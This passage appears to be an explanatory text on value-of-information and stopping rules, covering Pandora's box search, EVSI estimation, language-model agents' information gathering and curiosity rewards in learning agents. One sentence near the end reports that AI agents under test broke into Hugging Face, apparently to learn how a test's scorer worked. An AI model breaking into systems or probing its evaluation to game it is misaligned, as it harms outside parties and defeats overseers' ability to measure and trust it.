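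Approval is weak evidence that an action is safe. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor who only watches and intervenes may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if he would never take those actions himself. The same applies to a manager who signs off a plan more complicated than any she would have made. Her approval allows the trial to go ahead, but it should lower the operator's estimate of the expected harm only if she knows something about the hazard. If she refuses without giving a reason, the operator may learn nothing about the lift but still can't run the trial, however high the residual value.

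## Which source to use next, and when to stop

The warehouse operator has four ways to learn about the new lift: the simulator, the other site's records, the engineer and the week-long trial on the floor. Starting with the cheapest is a sensible rule of thumb, because an almost free answer wastes little and may settle the matter. But a cheap source may have almost no chance of changing the decision, and several cheap sources together may cost more than the trial they were meant to replace.

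After every result, the operator can act on what it knows or pay for more evidence. Mathematicians call this an optimal-stopping problem. Write D for the evidence so far, Yᵢ for the result source i would give and cᵢ for its full cost, including expected harm and delay. The value of the operator's position is then

V(D) = max{ max over a of E[ U(a, θ) | D ], max over i of ( E[ V(D, Yᵢ) ] − cᵢ ) }

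The first term is the payoff from acting now. The second includes V again because each result leads to another choice of the same kind. Solving the equation exactly means working through every order of sources and every result. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013) point out in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* that even choosing the next test properly requires this, which is why analysts usually use an approximation.

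### A rule for opening boxes

One version of the problem has a simple exact answer, which Weitzman (1979) gave in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*. Pandora has a set of closed boxes, each with a reward inside. She knows the probability distribution of each reward, and the rewards are independent. She pays to open a box, can stop whenever she likes, and keeps only the best reward she has found. Ignoring delay, each box has a reservation value z that solves

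cost = E[ max(X − z, 0) ]

where X is the reward in the box. If Pandora already had a reward of z, opening the box would just break even. She should open the box with the highest z first, and stop when her best reward is at least as high as the z of every closed box.

Suppose opening either of two boxes costs 1. Box A contains 10 with probability 0.5 and is otherwise empty, so its z solves 0.5 × (10 − z) = 1, which gives 8. Box B contains 20 with probability 0.1 and is otherwise empty, so its z is 10. Pandora should open B first, even though its average reward is 2, compared with 5 for A. She earns 4.6 on average after costs if she starts with B, and 4.5 if she starts with A.

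B goes first because a reward of 20 would end the search and save the cost of opening A. If B is empty, A can still be opened. Even if A's bad outcome paid 7 instead of nothing, its z would stay at 8, because outcomes below z don't affect the calculation.

Weitzman's example compares two research projects, alpha and omega. Alpha is cheaper and faster, with a higher average reward and a better worst case. If the firm could pursue only one, it should choose alpha, which is worth 55.5, compared with 19.7 for omega. If it can pursue them in turn, it should start with omega, though that is worth only slightly more than starting with alpha (56.3 versus 55.9).

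### Evidence about the same unknown

The operator can't apply this rule directly to its four sources. Pandora takes home what she finds in one of the boxes, whereas the simulator and the engineer only provide evidence about the lift. The sources also bear on the same unknown, so a good result from one changes what the operator should expect from the others. Weitzman warned that the best strategy could become very complicated if the rewards were correlated. He thought it plausible that, other things being equal, Pandora should open a box earlier if it reveals a lot about the others.

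The rule fits better when an operator can choose from several new lifting methods and test each one separately. Even then, two methods that use the same gripper are likely to succeed or fail together. Gergatsouli and Tzamos (2023), in *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations*, applied the rule to correlated boxes anyway. They proved approximation guarantees, which limit how badly the rule can do but don't show that it is optimal.

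*Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (Xie, Astudillo and colleagues, 2024) adapts the rule to searches for the best settings of something expensive to test. After each test, the method updates its predictions for all the untried settings, recalculates their reservation values and tests the setting with the highest. The predictions therefore account for correlations between settings, but the method chooses the next test as if the remaining settings were unrelated.

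The usual alternative is to divide the expected improvement by the cost, much as Marco and colleagues divided information by effort. If every test costs the same, this method picks the same settings whether that cost is a cent or a million dollars. When costs differ, it can do arbitrarily worse than the best strategy, because it can keep choosing cheap tests of unpromising settings. In experiments, the reservation-value method matched or beat competing methods on a pest-control problem and a simulated lunar landing, but it did poorly on a robot-pushing task. *The Staged Pandora's Box* (2026) extends reservation values to multi-fidelity optimisation, which is closer to the operator's choice between a simulation and a trial.

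### Looking one step ahead

A common shortcut is to choose each experiment as if it were the last. Powell and Ryzhov (2018), in *Optimal Learning*, call the value of one more experiment the knowledge gradient. It is the experiment's EVSI, recalculated after each result. In one of their examples, the leading option has an estimated value of 28, and two others have estimates of 26 and 24. One more test is worth 0.57 for the option at 24 but only 0.40 for the option at 26. The estimate of 24 is less certain, with a standard deviation of 5 instead of 3, so a test could raise it further above 28.

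The knowledge gradient looks only one experiment ahead, so it is the right guide when only one experiment is left. Otherwise it can lead the operator to run the trial too soon. In the earlier figures, the trial alone had a net value of $33,900 to an undecided operator. Suppose the simulator costs $1,000, the records $500 and the engineer $100. The simulator's net value is $30,900, and the other two are worth much less, so an operator following the knowledge gradient runs the trial first. But if it used all three cheaper sources first and then ran the trial only when necessary, it would expect to gain $36,000. The one-step calculation leaves out the chance that the cheaper sources will make the trial unnecessary.

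The loss can be much larger. *The Price of Information in Combinatorial Optimization* (2017) gives an example with many cheap boxes and one expensive one. With illustrative numbers, each cheap box costs 1 and has a one in ten chance of containing 100, and the expensive box costs 91 and certainly contains 100. Opening any single box has an expected net value of 9. If the expensive box cost a cent less, a one-step rule would open it and stop with about 9. Opening cheap boxes until one contained 100 would take about ten attempts on average and leave about 90.

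### Two coins

One-step lookahead can also reject useful evidence altogether. Suppose two fair coins have been flipped and each is hidden under its own cup. A gambler can bet that they match, winning $10 if they do and losing $10 if they don't. Looking under a cup costs $1.

If she looks at one coin, the chance of a match is still one half, so that look alone is worth nothing, whichever cup she lifts. Under a one-step rule, she would therefore stop before looking at either coin. But seeing both coins would show her whether they match. She would accept the bet half the time and win $10, so the two looks are worth $5 together and cost $2. Using expected information gain doesn't fix the rule if she measures information about whether the coins match, because the first coin provides zero bits about that.

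The coins are complements, like the coded message and its key, and some of the facts in Ask2Decide were too. An operator that considers the strain reading and the engineer's explanation, but estimates the value of each separately, could reject both and conclude that only a full trial would help.

A one-step rule can also keep an agent on a mediocre source indefinitely. In an example from *Optimal and Myopic Information Acquisition* (2017), two of three signals are strong complements. A shortsighted decision-maker always chooses the third signal, while a patient one eventually uses only the complementary pair. In the warehouse, the third signal might be a crude count of crushed boxes, and the pair a precise gauge with an unknown offset and a test that measures the offset. Each day the count is more useful than either the gauge or the test alone, so nobody starts using either. *Overabundant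 Information and Learning Traps* (2018) shows that a community can get stuck this way if each member chooses the source that is best for his own prediction. The trap requires more sources than the problem needs. If none is redundant, the 2017 paper finds that shortsighted choices eventually become optimal.

Two sources can also change from substitutes to complements as beliefs change. *All Substitution Is Local* (2026) attributes this to how close the current beliefs are to the point where a different action becomes best. In the warehouse example, the four parts of the uncertainty became complements once the operator expected a large loss instead of a tie.

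### Why a small trial can look worthless

The same problem arises when you keep gathering one kind of evidence. In 1984, the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has no marginal value. *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) explains the intuition that a weak signal won't change someone's choice unless she is indifferent between her options. Chade and Schlee (2000), in *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information*, point out that since free information never hurts, returns must increase somewhere if the first small amount is worth nothing and the whole is worth something.

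To see this in the warehouse, suppose the cheaper sources have left the operator with an estimated gain of $30,000 and a standard deviation of $40,000. A week on the floor that revealed everything would be worth about $5,200, less than its $6,000 cost. But the operator could instead run one robot for $100 a day. Each day's result estimates the total gain with an independent error whose standard deviation is $120,000. The normal loss formula gives these values for trials of a fixed length:

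| Days | Value of the trial | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $37 | $100 | −$63 |
| 3 | $586 | $300 | +$286 |
| 6 | $1,461 | $600 | +$861 |
| 15 | $2,902 | $1,500 | +$1,402 |
| 30 | $3,822 | $3,000 | +$822 |

An operator that considered only the next day would never begin a trial, although fifteen days are worth nearly twice their cost. When applying the necessity test, the operator therefore has to consider several sizes of trial before rejecting a trial altogether. Powell and Ryzhov suggest choosing the number of repetitions with the highest average value per repetition, which is six here. That is a good way to compare options when tests are scarce, but when the price per day is known, the operator should maximise net value, which peaks at about fifteen days.

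This pattern doesn't always hold. If the operator started from an exact tie, the first day would be worth about $5,000 and the second would add less than $1,800. The pattern also depends on how information is measured. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) shows that returns diminish everywhere when information is measured in one natural unit. But the operator pays by the day, so it needs to know how much each day adds.

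Increasing returns also make it wasteful to spread a small trial over many variants. Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*, found that with many identical alternatives, it is often better to ignore some. In Powell and Ryzhov's version, someone has 50 tests to divide among 50 options. If the tests are accurate, each option should get one, but if they are very noisy, it is best to use all 50 tests on eight options picked arbitrarily.

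### A stopping rule and its errors

The operator can avoid most of these mistakes by comparing short plans instead of single steps. *Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization* (2009) takes this middle way between looking one step ahead and working through every sequence. For the warehouse, a workable rule is:

1. Calculate the EVPI that remains. If even the cheapest source costs more than that, stop.
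2. Otherwise, estimate the net value of each source alone, of pairs that might be complements, and of repeated trials of several lengths. Include plans that use cheaper sources first and run the trial only if its residual value then exceeds its cost.
3. If no plan has a positive net value, stop and take the action that looks best. If one does, carry out the first step of the best plan, update the estimates and start again.

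A real-world trial passes the necessity test when it is the first step of the best plan. Four sources give only 15 combinations to consider. Twenty possible questions give over a million combinations, but only 210 of these are single questions or pairs, so the operator might consider only those and ask the engineer which larger groups belong together.

The rule can stop too early if it leaves out a useful combination of sources. For example, suppose a bet depends on whether three fair coins show an even number of heads. A search limited to pairs would find nothing worth looking at, because seeing one or two of the coins doesn't change the odds, but seeing all three settles the bet. No general result guarantees that the loss from such omissions is small. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) explains that choosing one observation at a time achieves at least about 63% of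 the best possible value when returns diminish, but that the value of information for decisions doesn't meet this condition.

A stopping rule can also stop too early because its model is wrong. *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies a one-step rule that stops when no remaining test's expected improvement exceeds its cost. Paired with a suitable way of choosing tests, the rule does no worse on average than stopping after the first test, counting both the quality of the result and the cost of finding it. This guarantee limits wasted tests, but the rule can still skip useful ones, and the guarantee assumes a correct model. In practice, early estimates fluctuated so much that the rule could stop for no good reason, so the researchers didn't let any rule stop during the first 20 tests. Twenty compulsory tests may be acceptable when each one trains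 a small program, but they would defeat the purpose of the necessity test if each one could injure someone.

The rule ranked among the best three of seven rules on 21 to 28 of 35 tuning tasks, depending on how heavily costs counted and how the method chose its tests. It was the outright best on at most 14. In another benchmark, cruder rules did better on two of three image datasets, including one that stopped when the best result hadn't changed for five tests.

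When an operator stops too late, it has usually overestimated what the next source would add, as Dong and colleagues' agents apparently did when questions were expensive. Some rules ignore cost and hardly ever stop. Two of the competing rules that Xie and colleagues tested often ran until they reached the limit of 200 tests. Considering more plans makes overestimation more likely, because the plan with the highest estimate is often one the operator has overrated. An operator that considers larger combinations of sources to avoid missing complements will therefore also start more plans that aren't worth their cost.

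Stopping early isn't necessarily the cautious choice. If the operator stops when the estimated gain is −$30,000, it keeps the old lift and may miss a better method. If the estimate is +$30,000, it adopts the new lift across the whole warehouse without having tried it on the floor.

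## Estimating what a trial would still add

The stopping rule uses the remaining EVPI and the EVSI of each plan. For the warehouse, the normal loss formula gives both. When a problem doesn't fit that formula, the analyst usually has to estimate these values by simulation, and some of the errors in those estimates make a useless trial look worth running.

### The cheap screen

The EVPI is the easiest value to estimate because it requires only draws from current beliefs. The operator draws 10,000 possible gains from the new lift, based on what it believes after using the cheaper sources. It replaces every loss with zero, since with perfect information it would have kept the old lift. It then averages the results and subtracts the expected payoff of the action that looks best today. If the operator is undecided, the EVPI should be about $16,000, and 10,000 draws will usually give an estimate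 within $500 of that. If the estimate is below the trial's cost of $6,000, the operator can stop without designing a trial.

The order matters because the EVPI was $39,900 before the operator used the cheaper sources, so almost any trial would have passed the screen. Medical researchers use the same screen. *Cost-effectiveness of direct surgery versus preoperative octreotide therapy*, which compares treatments for pituitary tumours, estimates the EVPI first and goes on to finer measures only if a study could be worthwhile.

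A second screen applies to a trial that can resolve only part of the uncertainty. *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information using Efficient Nested Monte Carlo* (2017) suggests calculating the value of knowing that part exactly, and rejecting the trial if that value is low. Suppose the operator's estimated gain is $20,000. The EVPI is $7,900, so the trial passes the first screen. But if the trial would measure only joint wear, which accounts for a quarter of the remaining variance, even perfect knowledge of wear would be worth only $1,700.

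### A simulation inside a simulation

A trial that survives the screens needs an EVSI. The most direct estimator is nested Monte Carlo, which imitates the whole process of running a trial and learning from it:

1. Draw a possible truth from current beliefs, and simulate the trial result it would produce.
2. Draw many possible truths from the posterior for that result.
3. Average each action's payoff over those draws, and record the highest average.
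4. Repeat for many simulated results, average the recorded payoffs, and subtract the expected payoff of the best action today.

The second step is usually the hardest. Hironaka, Giles and colleagues point out in *Multilevel Monte Carlo estimation of the expected value of sample information* (2019) that it is easy to simulate a trial result from an assumed true value, but often hard to draw possible true values that fit a given result. The method is also slow, because halving the error takes 8 to 16 times as much computing, compared with 4 times for an ordinary average.

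Nested simulation also tends to overstate what a trial is worth. Suppose the operator is exactly undecided and the "trial" is a coin toss. No result should change its estimate, so the trial is worth nothing. But if the program computes each posterior average from 100 draws with a standard deviation of $40,000, that average will typically be wrong by about $4,000. The simulated operator adopts the new lift when the error is positive, which the program records as a gain, and keeps the old lift when the error is negative, which the program records as zero. The errors therefore don't cancel, and the coin toss appears to be worth about 0.4 × $4,000, or $1,600.

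| Draws for each simulated result | Typical error in the average | Apparent value of the coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $4,000 | $1,600 |
| 1,000 | $1,300 | $500 |
| 10,000 | $400 | $160 |

Simulating more coin tosses only estimates the wrong figure more precisely. *Unbiased Monte Carlo estimation for the expected value of partial perfect information* (2016) attributes the same kind of bias to Jensen's inequality. Here, that means picking the highest of several noisy averages gives too high a figure on average.

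The bias is much smaller for a useful trial. A trial that removed half the remaining variance would be worth $11,300 to the undecided operator, and nested simulation with 100 draws would overstate that by only about $60. So the bias is largest for the trials that the necessity test should reject. The operator can check for it by running the program on a coin toss before using it on a real trial.

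One remedy is to choose the action with one set of draws and calculate its payoff with another. The estimated value of the coin toss is then zero on average. The estimate for a useful trial will be slightly too low, because noise sometimes leads the program to choose the worse action.

Hironaka and colleagues reduce the computing instead. Their multilevel method makes many rough estimates with few inner draws, then estimates how much the answer changes each time the number of draws doubles. These changes shrink as the number of draws grows, so the estimates that take the most computing need fewer repetitions. Under their assumptions, halving the error takes only four times as much computing.

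Their method reweights draws from current beliefs by how likely each one makes the simulated result, so it also avoids drawing from the posterior. This can fail in the same way as reweighting hospital records, because a very informative result may leave nearly all the weight on a few draws. The analyst then has to concentrate the draws around the truths that fit the result.

### Regression on simulated trials

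*Fast efficient computation of expected value of sample information* (Strong, Brennan and Oakley, 2013) removes the inner simulation. For the warehouse, the method would draw 5,000 possible truths, simulate one trial for each, and record the true gain alongside a summary of the trial's result. It would then fit a curve that predicts the gain from the summary. The curve's height at any result estimates the posterior mean, which is the average gain among the truths that could have produced that result. The operator replaces negative predictions with zero, averages all the predictions, and subtracts the best payoff available today.

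Vervaart, Strong and colleagues (2021), in *An Efficient Method for Computing Expected Value of Sample Information*, compared regression with nested simulation on two invented trials that measured how long patients lived. In one trial, the estimated value of twelve more months of follow-up was 4.25 months of life per patient by nested simulation and 4.28 by regression. Calculating all eight values in the study took nearly seven hours by nested simulation and 36 seconds by regression.

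They then allowed for uncertainty about which of four survival curves was correct. Nested simulation now took more than three days, while regression took 37 seconds. The value of the follow-up rose to about 7.5 months, because the new data would also help identify the right curve. Assuming a single curve would therefore have left out much of what the trial could add.

Regression depends on a good summary of the trial's data. Vervaart and colleagues used the number of deaths and the total time patients were at risk. A summary that omits useful information makes the trial look less valuable than it is. An overly flexible curve has the opposite effect. For example, if a worthless trial produced ten meaningless measurements, an ordinary regression on 5,000 simulated trials would still estimate its value at roughly $500 for the undecided operator.

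### Matching the spread

Moment matching, introduced in *Efficient Monte Carlo Estimation of the Expected Value of Sample Information* (2016), uses a small amount of nested simulation to estimate how much variance would remain, on average, after the trial. The difference between this and the current variance measures how much the trial would move the estimate. The method then shrinks the existing draws of the gain towards their average until their variance equals that difference. The shrunken draws stand in for the possible posterior means.

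Moment matching can require far fewer model runs than nested simulation. In one example from *Estimating the Expected Value of Sample Information across Different Sample Sizes* (2018), it needed 500,000 runs of the decision model to cover all the sample sizes, while nested simulation needed a billion for each size.

But matching the average and the spread doesn't guarantee that the distribution has the right shape. In the clinic example, where there are only two possible truths, the one-patient trial is worth 1 cure and the laboratory assay is worth nothing. Moment matching would value the trial at 1.6 cures and the assay at 1.7, so the director would choose the assay. Moment matching is much safer when the uncertainty is smooth and the trial is large, but a lifting method that very occasionally injures someone could cause the same kind of error.

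### Trials that change as results arrive

All of these estimators are simplest for a trial with a fixed design. Vervaart and colleagues left out trials that can stop early or change what they test, because the number of subproblems can become very large.

One alternative is Deep Adaptive Design, which Adam Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021. It does most of the computing in advance by training a neural network on simulated trials. The network can then choose each new experiment almost instantly from the results so far. It is trained to maximise expected information gain, so an operator with a specific decision to make would need to train a network on payoffs and costs instead.

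The operator can test such a network on fresh simulated trials. The truth is known in each one, so the payoff of the final decision can be calculated without any inner simulation. The average payoff, after costs, is an unbiased estimate of what the network's plan achieves, which is at most what the best possible plan would achieve. If the network has learned badly, the operator will underestimate what a well-run trial could add. The network may also choose poorly if the real results look unlike anything in the simulations.

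### A cancer drug and an unfinished trial

Health economists call Raiffa and Schlaifer's net gain the expected net benefit of sampling, and add it up over everyone the decision affects:

net benefit = EVSI per patient × number of patients who can still benefit − cost of the study − health lost by waiting

*Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* (Vervaart, 2024) works through a decision by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England, on whether to approve pembrolizumab plus axitinib for advanced kidney cancer. The trial compared this combination with sunitinib, an existing drug, in 861 patients, of whom only 156 had died after a median follow-up of 12.8 months. The researchers planned to continue until there had been 404 deaths, which would take about another 31 months.

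Vervaart rebuilt the economic model from published information and drew 5,000 possible sets of survival rates, costs and other inputs. For each set, he simulated how many of the remaining patients would die during further follow-up, allowing for dropouts. He then used regression to estimate how the new data would change the expected benefit of each treatment, valuing a year of healthy life at £30,000.

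The manufacturer had already committed to the follow-up, so the health service would pay only £100,000 for a second appraisal. About 277 new patients a month would need treatment, and the decision would matter for 90 months. If 70 of those months remained after the new data arrived, the decision would affect about 19,000 patients, so information worth just over £5 per patient would cover the cost of the appraisal.

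Longer follow-up improves the evidence but leaves fewer patients to benefit from it. The net benefit was highest if NICE approved the combination immediately and reviewed it after 18 more months of follow-up, well before the trial's planned end.

This result depends heavily on the price. The combination was too expensive at its list price, so Vervaart assumed a price just low enough to make it acceptable. At that price the decision is close to a tie, which is when evidence is worth most. When he halved the assumed price, waiting for evidence before approval had a negative net benefit, and immediate approval was better even if NICE could never reverse it. If reversing an approval took six months longer, the best choice changed to withholding approval until the data arrived.

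The number of patients a decision affects can matter more than the value of the information per patient. Breeze, Pidd and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the value for money, from a policy maker perspective*, considered 24 possible trials of an online programme to help people keep weight off. Two of them would each enrol 2,000 people for two years and cost about £2.6 million. The first was limited to people who had completed a diabetes remission programme, and the second included people from any weight-loss service. The information from each was worth about £20 per person, but the first trial would inform a decision affecting 960 people a year, compared with nearly 90,000 for the second. The first had a net benefit of −£2.4 million and the second +£13.2 million.

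Half of the 24 designs had a positive net benefit. Breeze and colleagues based their initial uncertainty about the programme's effect on a workshop with four experts, so with different experts, different designs might have had a positive net benefit.

### How learning agents estimate what they don't know

A robot that learns with a neural network usually has no explicit probability distribution to draw possible truths from. A common substitute is an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. Each network's prediction serves as one draw. Suppose five networks predict that the new lift will gain −$30,000, −$10,000, $5,000, $15,000 and $30,000. The average is $2,000. If the robot could learn which network was right, it would gain $10,000 on average, so the estimated EVPI is $8,000.

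Posterior sampling, another name for the Thompson sampling in the vending-machine simulations, uses one draw at a time. It is cheap to run, but it never calculates an EVSI, so it may try an action in the real world when a simulator could have answered the same question. (Other agents add a reward for novelty, which is also a poor substitute for an EVSI.)

Like SOReL's models, the networks in an ensemble can all make the same mistake because they are trained on the same records. Suppose the networks predict an average gain of $20,000. Their shared error has a standard deviation of $40,000, but their predictions have a standard deviation of only $18,000. A conclusive trial would be worth $7,900, but an operator who estimated its value from the spread of the predictions would get only $1,200. The operator would then skip a trial costing anywhere between those two amounts, even though it would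 be worth running. Adding more networks of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake.

In 2018, Ian Osband and colleagues proposed adding a different fixed random function to each network. Training cancels these functions out where there are data, but elsewhere the networks still disagree. This makes false agreement less likely, but how much the networks disagree about an untried action then depends partly on how large the designer made the random functions.

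### Giving language models the probabilities

In the tests described earlier, language-model agents made both kinds of stopping error. Dong and colleagues' agent asked too many questions when they were expensive, and one of Tang and colleagues' models asked hardly any. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, tested whether such agents do better when someone gives them explicit probabilities. They used Qwen3-8B, a small language model, in three settings:

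- **Boxes:** One of three boxes contains a prize. The agent can check a box or guess, and each check reduces the reward.
- **Questions:** The agent answers a factual question from memory or first retrieves a document, which reduces the reward by 35% to 90%.
- **Files:** The agent writes code to read a data file in an unknown format. It can test details of the format first or just run the code, and both reduce the reward.

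For the boxes, the researchers gave the agent each box's probability. For the questions, they had the model output a confidence level, then corrected it using the model's past accuracy. This reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 62 percentage points to 3. For the files, a small separate network estimated each file's likely format from its name.

| Setting | Average reward without explicit probabilities | Average reward with them |
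|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.476 | 0.625 |
| Questions | 0.283 | 0.293 |
| Files, no extra training | 0.229 | 0.240 |
| Files, after reinforcement learning | 0.259 | 0.268 |

The large gain on the boxes is partly unsurprising, because without the probabilities the agent couldn't know which box was most likely. A more informative result is that the probabilities didn't help when the researchers turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning. The agent then earned 0.436.

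Ding and colleagues also report that the agent's choices matched the best policy in 94% of the box problems. They describe that policy as guessing only when a box's probability exceeds the fraction of the reward left after a check, but this isn't always best with three boxes. If the probabilities are 40%, 30% and 30% and each check halves the reward, guessing immediately earns 0.40 on average, while checking first earns 0.35. The agent's rewards are therefore a safer measure than its match rate.

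In the other two settings, agents without explicit probabilities gave too little weight to the penalties for their actions. On the questions, the agent tended to answer if it had a plausible answer and to retrieve a document otherwise, whatever the penalty for retrieving. On the files, an agent trained with reinforcement learning always tested the format before running any code, even when the penalty for running the code was small. With explicit probabilities, the agent was more willing to run the code first when the penalty for failure was small.

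The improvement on the files after reinforcement learning was 3.5%, which was statistically significant at the two settings where running code was relatively cheap, but not at the other two. The gain on the questions was similar in size, and with 1,000 questions it could easily be due to chance. Larger models might also need less help.

The agent's reward also depended on the quality of the probabilities. When the researchers replaced the file-format estimates with equal probabilities for every option, the trained agent's reward fell to 0.251, slightly below the 0.259 it earned after training without estimates. Estimates that put 95% probability on a wrong format reduced its reward to 0.203.

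## Curiosity rewards that overvalue new real-world actions

Many learning agents never estimate what a trial would add to a decision. Their designers reward them for trying new things instead. This intrinsic reward is a bonus that the agent calculates from its own experience and adds to the extrinsic reward, which comes from the task:

total reward = task reward + β × bonus

The bonus may measure novelty, prediction error or information gain, and the designer sets its weight, β. Such bonuses have helped agents with some very difficult video games, where a bad action does almost no harm. In a warehouse, they can make the agent favor a real-world trial even when the trial's residual value is zero.

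### Rewards too rare to find by accident

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested agents in a simulated maze of nine rooms, with a single reward in the room furthest from the start. Agents trained on this reward alone never found it, so they had nothing to learn from. Agents that also received a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time.

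The bonus in that experiment was the agent's prediction error. A neural network f predicts the next observation from the present one, x, and the action, a. If x′ is what the agent then observes, and φ converts an image into a shorter list of numbers, then

bonus = ‖ f(x, a) − φ(x′) ‖²

which is the sum of the squared errors in the prediction. The network predicts badly in unfamiliar places, so the agent goes there. As the predictions improve, the bonus shrinks and the agent moves on.

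A designer could also count the agent's visits to each situation and pay a bonus of 1/√n on the nth visit. But an agent that sees the world through a camera hardly ever receives exactly the same image twice. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, found a simple substitute for counting. They gave one network, g, random settings and never changed them. They then trained a second network, p, on the agent's observations to copy the output of g:

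bonus = ‖ p(x′) − g(x′) ‖²

Because p copies the output of g well only for observations similar to those in its training, p's error shows how unfamiliar an observation is, even though the output of g has no meaning in itself. This method is called random network distillation (RND).

Its best-known success was in Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player has to avoid deadly obstacles and the rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. These are average scores from four of the six games in the comparison:

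| Game | No bonus | Prediction error | RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

Curiosity can work even without a task reward. In the *Large-Scale Study*, agents that received only a prediction-error bonus outscored random play in at least 70% of 48 Atari games. Burda and colleagues suggest this is because designers arrange game levels so that players who look for something new also make progress. Warehouses aren't designed that way, and even in a few of the games, curious agents did worse than random ones.

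### Where the bonus departs from residual value

The bonus depends on what the agent has experienced, while residual value also depends on the decision, the costs and the other available evidence. This difference causes four kinds of error.

**Facts that change no decision.** A robot can earn a bonus by discovering how labels peel off boxes, even though the operator would choose the same lift whatever the robot found. Like the formula for information gain, the bonus formula doesn't include payoffs. RND also divides the bonus by a running estimate of its typical variation, to keep its scale similar from game to game. A discovery that would save a dollar can therefore earn the same bonus as one that would save a million.

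**Irreducible noise.** Suppose a robot earns a curiosity bonus equal to its squared prediction error. It presses a button that displays 0 or 1, and at first it predicts ½, so it earns 0.25. If the button always displays 1, the robot soon learns to predict 1 and the bonus disappears. If the display is random, with 0 and 1 equally likely, ½ remains the best prediction and the robot earns 0.25 on every press. After 1,000 presses it has collected 250, although the presses have not improved its predictions.

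Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment about an agent that can't stop watching static. In the *Large-Scale Study*, Burda and colleagues put a TV in their maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. One of the two agents they tested described images by features that should mostly reflect what it could control, so it should ignore a TV that flickers by itself. But here it controlled the channel, so it too had a reason to keep watching. The TV drastically slowed both agents' learning, though with enough training they sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently.

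The same problem can occur without a TV. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with the prediction-error bonus ended up going back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the player's previous action at random, so near a doorway the agent could never predict which room it would be in next. This helps explain why it scored only 400, far less than the agent with no bonus. A network that is too small, or a sensor that misses something important, can also cause permanent prediction error.

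**Answers available elsewhere.** In the warehouse example, the cheaper sources reduced the trial's average value from $39,900 to $3,300, but a curiosity bonus would have stayed the same because p learns only from what the robot observes. The operator could also train p on simulated images, but the bonus would then fall wherever the simulation looked realistic, even if it was wrong. For example, a simulated lift that looked right but left out joint wear would lower the bonus for a real lift, even though the real lift could still reveal the wear.

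An agent spends little time in situations that usually kill it, so they remain unfamiliar and the bonus for them stays high. When Burda and colleagues plotted the RND bonus over one game, many of its peaks came when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy. Once the agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept returning to hazards. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues tentatively suggest that it may do this because such situations are rare in its experience.

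The agents in the *Large-Scale Study* tended to avoid dying, but only because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they already knew well. The researchers had hidden the end-of-game signal, so dying reduced an agent's reward only if the scenes that followed were familiar. A crash on the warehouse floor would earn the robot a large bonus, because it produces a scene the robot has never observed instead of returning it to a familiar starting point.

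Searching for information can also harm people outside the task. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked.

### Removing the noise

Most attempts to improve curiosity rewards have dealt with noise. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) explains why noise is a problem by treating the prediction-error bonus as a rough estimate of the value of information. This estimate makes sense only if the error falls when the agent sees the same thing again, which never happens with a noisy TV.

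RND avoids some of the problem because g always gives the same output for the same image. If a TV flips between a few preset pictures, p eventually learns them all. But an endless series of new pictures could still keep the agent watching.

Another approach is to estimate the noise and subtract it. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) does this with a network that predicts both the next observation and how variable it will be. "Aleatoric" uncertainty is the kind that more data can't reduce. The agent earns a bonus only for prediction error beyond the expected variation.

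An older idea, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, is to reward learning progress. The agent earns the amount by which its error falls after it learns from an observation, so it soon stops earning anything from static. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, developed this into a method called Learning Progress Monitoring. A second network learns how large the previous version of the prediction network's errors tended to be in each situation, and

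bonus = expected error of the previous version − error of the current version

with both errors on a logarithmic scale. In tests with noisy images, a 3D maze and Atari games, the method explored more of the maze and earned more task reward in Atari than the alternatives.

Hou and colleagues also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the bonus is zero exactly when the information gain is zero, and is otherwise at least proportional to the gain. They call the bonus a monotone indicator of information gain, but the theorem sets no upper limit on the bonus, so a larger bonus doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has learned more.

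*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) instead trains a second network to predict how much error will remain once the main network has learned all it can. The bonus is the current error minus that prediction. For the random button, both figures are about 0.25, so the bonus is close to zero. On a small grid where some moves had predictable results and others were random, an agent using this bonus learned faster and built a more accurate model than agents using prediction error, visit counts or RND. Bhaskara and Wang chose this simple setting to isolate the effect of the bonus, so the result is weak evidence about robots with cameras.

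Their method also treats anything the main network can't learn as noise. Bhaskara and Wang see this as an efficient use of a limited network. In a warehouse, however, the agent might stop investigating a jam that its network can't predict but an engineer could explain.

Even with a perfect noise filter, the agent would still try to learn how labels peel, ignore the engineer, and get more reward for near misses than for ordinary lifts.

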